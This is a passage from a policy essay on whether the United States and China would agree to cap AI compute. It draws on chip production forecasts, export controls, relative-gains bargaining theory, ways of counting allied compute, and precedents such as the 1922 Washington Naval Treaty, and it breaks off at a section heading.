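Huawei has since brought part of its programme forward. McGuire expected the Ascend 960, Huawei's first chip to beat the H200, in the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026 the company said that one version would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). An earlier launch helps only if Huawei can get enough memory to make the chip in large numbers.

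A share of Nvidia's production differs from the compute ratio because Nvidia sells to many countries, American companies also use chips from Google and Amazon, and China has other chipmakers and smuggled hardware. Old chips stay in use, so the ratio of stocks moves more slowly than the ratio of new chips. If the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, and they add 100 and 4 over the next year, the ratio of new compute is 25:1, but the ratio of stocks rises only from 10:1 to about 14:1.

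Estimates of the current ratio do not yet show such a rise. *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, put American compute at about seven times China's. The April estimate was 9:1 to 12:1, which would suggest that the lead had shrunk, but the two figures probably measure different things. The production forecasts are better evidence of which way the ratio will move than of what it will be in any particular year.

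### What export controls do to the path

Washington can change how fast China's compute would grow without a deal by deciding how many chips to sell it. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would be about 9% of Nvidia's 2026 output and would give China more computing power than it could produce in any single year before 2028 or 2029. The table combines these figures with McGuire's generous estimate of Huawei's output. It rests on three assumptions: the ratio of American to Chinese compute stock starts at 10:1, every Nvidia chip not sold to China counts as American, and the American stock doubles.

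| H200s sold to China in 2026 | Ratio of new chips | Ratio of stocks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25:1 | 14:1 |
| 2 million | 9:1 | 10:1 |
| 3 million | 7:1 | 8:1 |

The 2 million chips that the January rule could have allowed would have kept the ratio roughly the same. But the effect of such sales shrinks as Nvidia moves on to better chips. McGuire estimated that 4.5 million H200s would equal only 3% of Nvidia's output in 2027, so even with those sales the ratio of new chips would be about 19:1.

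Sales on this scale also use up chips that American companies want. CNAS found that chip production had become a binding constraint on building data centres in 2026, so each exported chip may mean one fewer for an American developer. At 10:1, the American loss changes the ratio much less than the Chinese gain does.

So far the sales appear to have been small. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate China's AI server market as Beijing pushed for self-reliance. By autumn, Huawei's Eric Xu was saying that the company's Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Xu was promoting Huawei's products, but Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark about a "paucity of orders" also suggests that sales were small. The top row of the table is therefore probably closest to what happened,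 although smuggling and machines rented abroad would make the true rise smaller.

Export policy also affects how much China wants a cap. If Washington promised to keep the ratio at 8:1 or 10:1 by adjusting sales, as Phillips-Robins and Tan and Congressman Moolenaar propose in different forms, Beijing would gain little in relative terms from a treaty that froze the ratio at that level. Tight controls worsen China's prospects without a deal, which makes a treaty more attractive to Beijing, but they also make waiting more attractive to Washington.

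### Whether the United States should wait

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, makes the fullest case for widening the lead first. Anthropic argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closes the gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. Anthropic supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go best when the United States has a large advantage. It also expects a close race to discourage safety measures, since companies would feel pressure to release models quickly and governments would hesitate to slow them down.

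Anthropic was not writing about a compute cap, and it sells models in competition with the Chinese companies it wants to restrain. Its forecast of a widening gap relies on an analysis with the same 4% and 2% figures as McGuire's, so it does not independently support them. The argument about talks is plausible for China, which would have more reason to sign as its prospects worsened, but it is weaker for the United States, which would have less. A government that waited until the ratio reached 15:1 would probably not then agree to freeze it at 10:1.

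*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives another reason to wait. It argues that the total number of chips matters less than whether China can gather enough of them for one leading laboratory. China can probably do that while the largest clusters have several hundred thousand chips. If a single training run needs millions by 2030, this will be much harder, even if the national ratio stays the same. Export controls would therefore hurt China more each year. This depends on training runs continuing to grow, and a cap on training would stop that growth. An American government that accepted the argument would see such a cap as giving up a future advantage.

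The case for freezing early is that the American lead may be near its peak. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls it fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly limit American construction while China mobilises to close the gap. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. It expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind through 2030, but around then Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuits to compensate for its lack of advanced lithography machines. China might also have its own versions of these machines some time after 2030.

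Such plans often fall behind schedule. Harithas relayed reports that Huawei aimed to make chips with a new lithography machine in 2026 and to mass-produce them in 2027, but Epoch AI expects the 2027 chips to be made with the older process. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company has chips to sell in China, claims that China is very close behind. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* disputes this.

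How soon decisive AI arrives probably matters more to Washington than any of these details. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the crucial period in 2027–28, when China's main chipmaker would still be catching up. If that is right, the United States would give up the years when its relative advantage would be greatest by freezing the ratio now. If decisive AI is ten years away, a freeze near the ratio's peak could protect a lead that would otherwise disappear. But fear of losing control of AI strengthens the case for freezing now if decisive AI is close, because a government that expects it in 2027 has the least time to make it safe.

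### Whether China should wait

People in China disagree about how the country's compute will grow, roughly according to whether they buy chips or sell them. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper. In January 2026, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering their expectations. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". These companies want Washington to relax its controls and Beijing to let them import more, so they have some reason to complain loudly.

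Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may already lag by up to nine months, and attributed this to export controls, domestic chip systems that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. On this view, China should want a freeze soon. If the production forecasts are right, the 15:1 ratio it fears in the opening example could arrive in little over a year.

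Huawei offers a more hopeful picture, as did an article of 28 November 2026 on the Chinese website Red Song Society. According to its headline, in a ChatGPT translation posted by Cowhig (2026) in *2026*, the relative gap in chips is narrowing while the absolute gap widens. For example, if American compute grew from 100 units to 400 and Chinese compute from 10 to 60, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to below 7:1 while the difference rose from 90 units to 340. A Chinese planner who cared about the ratio would wait, while one who cared about the difference would want a freeze. The article is weak evidence of what officials in Beijing believe, because its headline describes the author as an American commentator.

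The government's behaviour is more informative. If Beijing expected to fall decisively behind within two years, it should have urged its companies to buy every H200 they could. McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of weaker Nvidia chips was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better ones. Washington then offered better ones, but purchases still seem to have stayed low. China appears willing to accept a worse ratio now in return for an industry that Washington cannot cut off. That would make sense if it expected the decisive years to come later. It may also distrust American chips, or underestimate how short of compute its companies are.

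Another reason for the weaker side to wait is that it can hide what it is doing. CSIS suggests that China would conceal both its weaknesses and its breakthroughs, and that the United States might learn of a major advance one or two years late. If so, Washington cannot be confident about how it would fare without a deal. That uncertainty might push a cautious American government towards an early freeze, but it would also make that government doubt any Chinese declaration of chip stocks.

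### Why promises fail when power shifts

The United States could try to reassure China by promising to stop once it had a comfortable lead. Powell's reasoning about shifting power implies that China should not believe the promise, because the United States would have no reason to keep it once it was stronger.

Suppose the two countries are dividing influence over AI worth 100 points. A race that starts now would leave China with 30 and the United States with 70, but each would also lose 5 points by racing. In three years, after the American lead has grown, a race would leave China with 10. The United States could then get 90 − 5 = 85 by racing, so it would concede no more than 15, even if it had promised more. China can get 30 − 5 = 25 by racing now, so it should refuse to hold back.

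If a freeze stopped the shift, China could still expect 25 from a race in three years and the United States 65. Any division that gave China between 25 and 35 would therefore still be better for both than a race. Freezing only chip stocks would not stop the shift if factories kept improving. China might sign at 10:1, build better factories under the agreement, and ask for 3:1 once it could reach that ratio by leaving. The United States should expect this and might refuse a cap even if the initial terms were good for it.

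Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes the whole relative-gains problem as a commitment failure of this kind. The usual remedy, answering cheating with cheating, may not work because a state that has lost ground may no longer be able to hurt its rival. Fearon adds that the problem blocks cooperation only if the states cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their current bargaining power, a condition that supporters of the relative-gains argument had neglected. A ratio freeze that covered factories and research would be an attempt at such a division.

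### Why lasting deals invite delay

Even a credible freeze needs an agreed ratio, and each government may hold out for a better one. Fearon models this as a war of attrition. Two states can choose between two deals, each prefers a different one, and neither gets any benefit until one gives way. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

s ÷ [r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − s)].

Here s is the difference between the two deals in each state's share of the yearly benefits, r is the yearly rate at which the states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are their yearly costs of having no deal. The two states' benefits from a deal add up to 1 a year. Suppose the United States would get 0.7 of them at a ratio of 12:1 and 0.3 at 3:1, with the rest going to China, so s is 0.4.

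| Discount rate | Expected delay if no deal costs each side 0.2 a year | Expected delay if it costs each side 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 years | 9 months |
| 10% | 4 years | 18 months |
| 5% | 8 years | 3 years |

Governments that care more about the future hold out longer, because they put more value on the years in which the winner would have the better ratio. A strong fear of an uncontrolled race shortens the delay. A temporary freeze would also shorten it, because two years of a better ratio are less worth holding out for than thirty, but both governments would spend those two years preparing for the next negotiation.

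Each government also has a reason to look patient. In a second version of the model, the states do not know each other's costs, and those with lower costs hold out longer. With costs between 1 and 2 and a discount rate of 10%, a state with a cost of 2 gives way at once, one with a cost of 1.5 waits four years, and one with a cost of 1.1 waits 17 years. An American or Chinese official who says the race is going well may therefore be saying so as a bargaining tactic.

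Fearon's best example is a June 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, then the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". But the Soviet Union went on competing for more than three decades. The present case for waiting while the lead in chips widens is similar to Dulles's.

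These delay estimates assume that the two deals stay equally valuable while the states argue, but compute is growing too fast for that. After a four-year stalemate, the original 10:1 ratio might no longer be achievable, and the side whose relative position was improving would have had an extra reason to stall. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to stall, or to rush to buy chips at the last minute, by basing the cap on chip stocks at an earlier date, but both governments would then have to trust a count made after the fact.

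Hard bargaining can also look like fear of relative gains. A demand for 12:1 is evidence of that fear only if American leaders believe that China would use a ratio more favorable to it for threats or extortion. They may want only a larger share of the income. Fearon also expects states not to bargain seriously over a deal they think would be unenforceable. Doubts about inspection may therefore explain the absence of talks on a compute cap as much as the 10:1 ratio does.

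### Does the side falling behind want a deal more?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that the party falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the leader does. The timing rule supports this if "falling behind" means that the party's relative position is expected to worsen. A state that is behind but catching up has a relative-gains reason to wait, and a leader whose advantage is shrinking has one to sign. Kokotajlo accepts that if China were catching up, it would want a deal less and the United States would want one more.

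In Fearon's model, a state with more to lose from having no deal will accept worse terms. Suppose the side that gets 0.3 a year in the example above could get 1.5 a year from undetected cheating. If it would lose 1 a year after a breakdown instead of 0.2, it will keep complying even when inspectors take about twice as long to detect cheating. Japan made a similar calculation when it accepted a smaller battleship quota in 1922.

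But a state that wants a freeze may still refuse the inspections that make one possible. The Soviet Union was behind in the 1950s and still rejected inspections on its territory. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that inspectors would spy, Nikita Khrushchev compared them to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese. A weaker state has more to fear from inspections because they show its rival exactly how weak it is and where its few important sites are. China might badly want to stop the American lead from growing but still refuse to let inspectors count its chips.

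China's leaders may also not think their country is falling behind. China makes far more batteries, solar panels and electric cars than the United States. Its leaders have watched it catch up in one industry after another, so a two-year forecast about memory chips may not persuade them that they need a treaty.

Kokotajlo's claim therefore holds better for the next two years than for the 2030s, and it concerns only one of the two countries that would have to agree. On present forecasts, a freeze at 10:1 would be a relative gain for China, so the United States would have grounds to ask for something in return. Unusually open inspections would be a natural request. China would not have to give up any chips, and the United States would get a reliable count of the stocks it was agreeing to freeze.

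## Third states and allied blocs

A freeze between the United States and China would leave every other government free to keep buying chips. Some of these governments are American allies, some host the factories that AI chips depend on, and a few have enough money and electricity to become large holders of compute. Their choices affect how much the United States and China fear each other's gains, and make it harder to say which chips are American.

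### Why more states can weaken the concern

Snidal argued in 1991 that relative-gains concerns do most of their damage when there are only two states. Suppose each of two states can comply with a limit or build secretly, with these invented payoffs:

| | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both comply | 5 each |
| One builds, the other complies | 3 for the builder, 1 for the other |
| Both build | 2 each |

A state that looked only at its own payoff would comply if it expected the other to. If both states have a k of 2, however, a state that builds alone scores 3 + 2 × 2 = 7, compared with 5 if it complies as well. A state that complies alone scores 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, compared with 2 if it builds too. Each state now does better by building, whatever the other does, so the concern for relative gains has created the Prisoner's Dilemma that Axelrod and Keohane started from.

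That requires k to be above 1 in this example. Snidal found that relative gains matter much less when states are not already in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The model can be extended to more states of the same size, each with the same arrangement with every other and all complying. A state that then cheats one partner loses 2 points, and that partner loses 4. If there are only two states, the cheater gains 2 points relative to its rival. A third state would lose nothing, so the cheater's rivals would lose 2 points on average, and the cheater would gain nothing relative to that average.

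| Number of equal states | Cheat's loss | Average rival's loss | Change in the cheat's score at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 | −3.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | −4 |

With three or more states, no state benefits from cheating at any value of k, because a state that harms itself to hurt one rival falls behind the others.

Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it, and Snidal answered with a further proof that his result did not depend on them (Grieco et al., 1993). Mosher (2003) changed two other assumptions in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*. In Mosher's model, states compare percentage gains, and new states appear when an existing one breaks up. With these changes, relative-gains concerns can still block cooperation under many conditions. The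 percentage assumption suits compute quite well. If the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10, a gain of 5 units each is a 5% increase for the United States and a 50% increase for China.

More states also make an agreement harder to keep, for reasons unrelated to rank. *A Theory of International Co-operation* studies treaties that no outside authority enforces, and finds that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. Depending on the problem, three countries can be too many or 200 can be few enough. Adding a third state could therefore reduce two rivals' fear of each other while making their agreement more likely to collapse.

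### Two large holders and many outsiders

AI looks close to the two-state case. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). But the remaining 18% of the compute added since 2022 is nearly twice China's share. No single outsider holds much of it, so outsiders matter mainly as a group or for what they might build later.

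Snidal's reasoning also fits a trade agreement better than a compute cap. Trading with each other gives two states an advantage over states that do not, but limiting their own chips puts them at a disadvantage to outsiders, who give up nothing and still benefit from the lower risk of losing control of AI.

The cap that is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China gives the United States a score of 2 at k = 1, so it accepts. If a third state stays outside the cap, keeps building and gains 12, the average gain of the United States' two rivals is 9. The American score then falls to 4 − 5 = −1, and the United States refuses a cap it would have accepted in a world of two states. This assumes that the United States worries about the outsider as much as about China, though it would probably worry much less if the outsider were Japan.

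Third states could quickly gain ground on a capped United States and China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 gigawatts by 2031. It forecasts almost 21 gigawatts for Europe by then and 41 gigawatts (about 11% of the total) for other countries outside the United States and China. Their combined capacity would be twice the world total in early 2026. If the United States and China froze their compute at early 2026 levels and everyone else built as forecast, third states would have more than twice as much as the two countries combined.

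The comparison is extreme, because American companies would own many of those foreign data centres and a cap might bind them too. But Europe 2031 also points out that the supply chain is already making chips at close to full capacity, wherever they are shipped, so other buyers could get any chips that American and Chinese buyers gave up, unless the agreement also limited production.

### Four ways to count the same chips

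Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, divided like this:

| Location | Total | Owned by American companies | Owned by Chinese companies | Owned by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| American allies in Europe and Asia | 20 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Gulf states and other partners | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

Of the 10 units in China, 4 run on Chinese chips and 6 on American ones. All the compute elsewhere runs on American chips. Negotiators could then defend any of these ratios:

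| Counted by | American side | Chinese side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 60 | 10 | 6:1 |
| Owner | 75 | 10 | 7.5:1 |
| Alliance, including partners | 90 | 10 | 9:1 |
| Chip supplier | 96 | 4 | 24:1 |

If the two governments agreed on a 6:1 ratio and China kept its 10 units, counting compute by location would require no American cuts. Counting by owner would require American companies to give up 15 units, and counting by alliance would require the United States and its partners to give up 30. Washington would therefore prefer to count by location, and Beijing would prefer to count by alliance.

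A cap that counted only the machines located in each country would let American companies keep expanding abroad. Washington would still want to count any machines that Chinese companies owned or rented in other countries, so it might ask for a different rule for China.

Beijing could cite the supplier count as evidence of American dominance, but would be unwise to accept limits based on it, because they would hold China's chip industry at one twenty-fourth of America's. The United States would dislike the supplier count because it would count the 6 units of American chips inside China toward the American total.

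The alliance count depends on which states it includes. If the Gulf states and other partners were neutral, the ratio of the American bloc to the Chinese bloc would be 80:10, or 8:1. If they sided with China, it would be 80:20, or 4:1. American companies own 3 of the partners' 10 units, but a host government could seize them. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue more generally, in *AI supply chain country report*, that neither a company's headquarters nor its production site is enough to establish government control. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. In Vietnam, local companies hold one and the territory hosts four.

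Real estimates of the ratio vary almost as much. Epoch AI's figures by location give about 7:1, or 9:1 if all the compute outside China counts as American or allied. Counting by owner gives 14:1, because Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies hold only about 5%, according to Europe 2031.

The owner count leaves out smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the country's total compute, and including it would lower the ratio to about 9:1. Because the range is so wide, inspectors could change the ratio substantially by finding out where these chips are.

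The gap in AI compute is widest when measured by supplier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon, with a small but growing share for Huawei.

Estimates of compute share also depend on the unit. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Chinese companies' 5% share becomes 11.5% when measured by electricity use.

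None of these counts shows who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and Epoch AI counts that compute under the cloud companies that own it. In September 2026, Epoch AI began estimating chip use separately for five leading developers, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An inspector looking for a banned training run would need that information for every large customer.

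### Suppliers and hosts

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands matter mainly for what they supply. Chip-making depends on Taiwan's factories, South Korea's memory, Dutch machines for printing circuits, and Japanese companies, which make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in the printing. A country can be an important supplier without having much compute of its own. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known cluster of AI chips operating in South Korea, though developers have announced projects of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt there.

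These states would lose income under a cap. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites an estimate that world exports of AI-related goods totaled $3.8 trillion in 2025, of which Taiwan supplied 12%, or about $460 billion. The category includes many ordinary electronics, so a cap would threaten only part of that sum, but that part would still be a large loss for an economy of Taiwan's size. Taipei might also worry that the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan once American demand for chips fell.

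The Gulf states are more likely to become large holders of compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that bringing a data centre into operation takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 24 in the United States, though war in the Middle East could add delays. Developers have announced projects totalling 5 gigawatts in the Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. Five gigawatts could power about 3.6 million H100s, or about a fifth of Stanford HAI's worldwide figure of 17.1 million. Announced projects are often scaled back or delayed, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

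Washington has some control over AI chips in the Gulf even when it does not own them. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) recommended that Gulf buyers report where their chips are and ask for American permission before passing them on. The strongest sanction is to refuse future export licences, because AI chips last only three to five years and buyers will need replacements. This influence would help enforce a cap, but it also gives China a good reason to count Gulf data centres as American.

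Europe has money and several supply-chain strengths but very little compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Europe 2031 forecasts that the continent's share of the world's compute will rise from about 5% to 8% in 2028, then fall back to just over 5% by 2031.

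Chips can also reach China through a third state. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but the mismatch does not prove it. Inspectors who worked only in the United States and China would see only one end of this trade.

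### British and French missiles

The Soviet Union faced a similar problem with America's allies. Britain and France had their own nuclear missiles, and Moscow argued that it had to plan for all the weapons NATO members could fire at it. Washington replied that it could not bargain over forces it did not command.

The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms did not cover British and French forces. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines and the United States up to 44. The Soviet Union declared that this higher limit only partly compensated for its disadvantages, and claimed the right to add submarines if America's allies went beyond the nine they already had or were building. The United States rejected that claim.

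The dispute returned in the talks on medium-range missiles. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to reduce Soviet missiles in Europe to 162, the number that Britain and France had between them. The United States, Britain and France refused, and the talks broke down the following year. Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand in 1986, and the 1987 treaty eliminated the American and Soviet medium-range missiles without limiting British or French ones.

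The precedent suggests that a rival can leave allied forces out if it wants an agreement badly enough. But Moscow took little risk in doing so, because it had thousands of strategic warheads and the allied forces were small by comparison. China's position is much weaker, since the compute outside the two countries is nearly twice China's. American companies also own many of the data centres in allied countries, whereas London and Paris commanded their own missiles. Beijing would have a better case for counting allied compute than Moscow had for counting allied missiles.

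### A third power that could break out

A capable third party would be a particular problem for Plan A's proposal that each side should be able to destroy the other's data centres. Forethought considers what would happen if Europe caught up. Some European data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so the United States could not destroy all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also break out together, and the United States could not stop them.

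China would have the same fear about the United States and Europe, probably with more reason. The problem would grow as outsiders gained compute, and under Plan A they would hold 45% of the world's compute by 2040.

Snidal's result therefore doesn't carry over easily to breakout. When there are more rivals, a state gains less from hurting one of them slightly, but their number does not protect anyone from a state or coalition that gains a decisive strategic advantage over all the others. Each additional state that could gain such an advantage also has to be monitored.

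### Bringing outsiders in

Negotiators could set bloc ceilings, with one limit for the United States and its allies and another for China and its partners. This would address China's complaint about allied compute, but every data centre built in France or Japan would reduce what American companies could build at home. The allies would have to accept shares of a limit that Washington had negotiated, which Britain and France refused to do with their missiles. A bloc ceiling would also group many states back into two sides, the arrangement in which Snidal expected relative-gains concerns to be strongest.

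An accession clause would require a state to join once it held a set share of the world's compute, such as 2%. Only a few governments would have to take part at first, which should make the agreement easier to sustain. But a government could stay just below the threshold or split its chips with a neighbour. The treaty might let the United States and China raise their own limits if an outsider refused to join, as Moscow wanted to do with submarines. That would protect their relative positions, but each increase would weaken the cap.

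Supply controls look like the best way to restrain outsiders, because nobody can build a large stock of advanced chips without the same few suppliers. CNAS argues that the current shortage gives the United States more leverage over where chips go. If the suppliers cut off a state whose chips last four years, that state would lose about a quarter of its stock each year.

The same controls would appeal much less to China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, and most of the important suppliers are American partners. Beijing would want a say in how those suppliers used their power, and probably its own inspectors at the factories. It would also object to any treaty that Taiwan signed as a state. Negotiators could avoid that by having TSMC make its commitments in contracts with its customers, but Beijing would then depend on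 a Taiwanese company and American courts to enforce them. Chinese factories would need separate limits, because no foreign supplier could stop them from selling chips to outsiders.

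## How states have treated unequal gains and unequal limits before

No two states have negotiated a compute cap, so the best evidence on how governments respond to unequal bargains comes from negotiations over trade, warships and missiles. Neorealists expect governments to refuse or renegotiate bargains that favour a rival, even when nobody can cheat. Institutionalists expect such bargains to last as long as both sides gain and each can see what the other is doing.

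### Trade rules between allies

In *Cooperation among Nations*, Grieco tested neorealism on a case where it should have been weak, trade between the United States and the European Community. The two were long-standing allies against the Soviet Union, so by Grieco's own account k should have been low. During the Tokyo Round, the world trade talks of 1973–79, governments agreed on six codes to limit trade barriers other than tariffs, such as product standards and state purchasing rules that favour local firms. Grieco used archival records to compare how well neorealism and institutionalism explained what governments did with these codes. Institutionalists would expect the most trouble where cheating was hard to detect, while neorealists would expect it where one side's companies stood to gain more.

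Grieco found that some codes worked better than others and that European resistance was strongest where officials expected American companies to gain more. For example, the Community kept its state telephone companies out of the purchasing code, so American manufacturers could not use the code to compete for those companies' orders.

This supports neorealism less than it seems to, because a European government that cared only about jobs at its own telephone manufacturers would have done the same. In Grieco's notation, the Community may have refused because V, its own payoff, was low, without giving any weight to the gap in payoffs. Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy* (1996) criticizes earlier relative-gains studies in general for failing to separate policies meant to protect security from those meant to protect prosperity.

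### American technology and Japan

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examined American policy towards Japan in three industries in the late 1980s. Japan was an ally, but its companies were overtaking American ones in several technologies. Institutionalists would expect Washington to keep pursuing joint gains, while neorealists would expect it to worry more about relative gains as Japan caught up and the Soviet threat faded.

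The results differed by industry. A 1988 agreement called for American and Japanese companies to develop the FSX, a fighter aircraft based on the American F-16. Critics in Congress feared that the project would teach Japan to build airliners. The Bush administration reopened the deal in 1989, secured about 40% of the production work for American companies and restricted Japan's access to flight-control software. Washington also threatened trade sanctions until Japan opened its government's satellite purchases to foreign suppliers. American manufacturers of high-definition television wanted public money to catch up with Japan, but the White House refused because it opposed subsidies for particular industries.

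Mastanduno concluded that relative gains mattered, but that how much they influenced policy depended on which officials controlled the decision and what they believed about the role of government. That makes it harder to treat k as a property of a whole state, since the same administration behaved as if k were high for fighters and close to zero for televisions. The FSX is also a useful precedent for a side-payment, because Washington went ahead with the project once it was guaranteed a share of the work.

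Three prominent disputes cannot show how often governments worry about relative gains, because quiet cooperation attracts less attention. Few American officials expected Japan to attack the United States, so the disputes are better evidence of commercial rivalry than of fear of attack. Japan's own behaviour also suggests commercial rivalry. In the 1990s it guarded its relative position in trade more closely against the United States and Western Europe than against China, although the United States was its main military ally.

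### Trade between future enemies

Liberman looked at pairs of states that had much more to fear from each other. Before 1914, Britain traded freely with Germany, whose steel industry had overtaken Britain's. Joseph Chamberlain campaigned for tariffs from 1903, but British voters rejected them in the 1906 election. The United States sold Japan oil and scrap metal through most of the 1930s, while Japan was fighting in China. If security fears made states refuse trade that strengthened a rival, Britain and the United States would have restricted this trade much earlier.

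Liberman concludes that relative economic gains matter little when there are several great powers. A state that cuts trade with one rival may fall behind the others and may turn that rival into a more dangerous enemy. The American oil embargo of 1941 illustrates the second risk, because it left Japan to choose between giving up its conquests and seizing oil by force.

Both cases ended in war, so neorealists can reply that Britain and the United States were wrong to tolerate their rivals' gains. Liberman's conclusion also applies less easily to compute, because most of it belongs to two countries.

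*Sleeping with the Enemy* followed trade between seven pairs of states since 1870 and found that, in most cases, war did not significantly affect it. *Trade in War* argues that whether trade continues depends on the product. A state bans sales to an enemy when the enemy can quickly turn the goods into fighting power and a ban would do little lasting damage to the state's own revenue. Otherwise, it keeps trading.

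AI chips are an awkward case under this rule. They can add to a state's cyber power quickly but lead to new weapons only slowly, and Nvidia would lose a lot of income under a complete ban. Washington's policy of licensing the H200 while withholding Nvidia's newest chips is the kind of compromise one would expect under the rule.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The closest precedent for an unequal compute cap is the naval treaty that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in February 1922. After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued large shipbuilding programmes, and Britain felt it had to match them. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference by proposing that the powers build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap those under construction. Under his plan, the American,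 British and Japanese fleets would then stay at a ratio of 5:5:3 by tonnage.

EBSCO gives the resulting limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No single ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

Japan's navy wanted 70% of American strength instead of 60%. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Japanese planners had calculated that they needed at least 70% to win a war in the western Pacific, close to their own bases, and American planners had reached much the same figure. For the main battle to be even, Japanese submarines and aircraft would first have to destroy 30% of the American fleet as it crossed the ocean if Japan had the 70% ratio, or 40% if it had the 60% ratio. The difference between the two ratios was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest permitted size.

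Neorealists would expect Japan to refuse 60%, or to demand something that made the gap less dangerous. Japan did the latter. Its chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, obtained Article XIX, in which the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to strengthen their fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet sent to fight Japan would therefore have no strong base nearby for repairs. The article compensated Japan for its lower limit by reducing what the United States could do with its larger fleet, and many American naval officers disliked it for that reason.

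Kato also compared the treaty with what would happen without it. The American economy was about six times as large as Japan's, and the United States had 15 capital ships under construction when the conference opened. Japan's navy was already taking about a third of the government's budget. In an unrestricted race, Japan would probably have fallen well below 60%, so under the timing rule the treaty was a relative gain for Japan, and it also saved a lot of money. Kato's chief naval aide, the president of the Naval Staff College, drew the opposite conclusion from American industrial power. He thought war was inevitable and Japan had to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible.

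Britain also gave up a lead because of what it expected to happen without a deal. The Japanese delegation put the existing fleets at 147 for Britain, 100 for the United States and 70.5 for Japan. But many British ships were becoming obsolete, and Britain preferred equality with the United States to the risk of finishing third in a new race.

Washington also had a reason to stop building, because the American public wanted disarmament and Congress might not have paid for all the ships under construction. Japan feared what American shipyards could build, so each government could regard 5:3 as better than what it expected without a treaty. But the United States had better information, because its codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to. Hughes could therefore hold out for that figure without much risk of losing the treaty.

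### Cruisers and Japan's withdrawal

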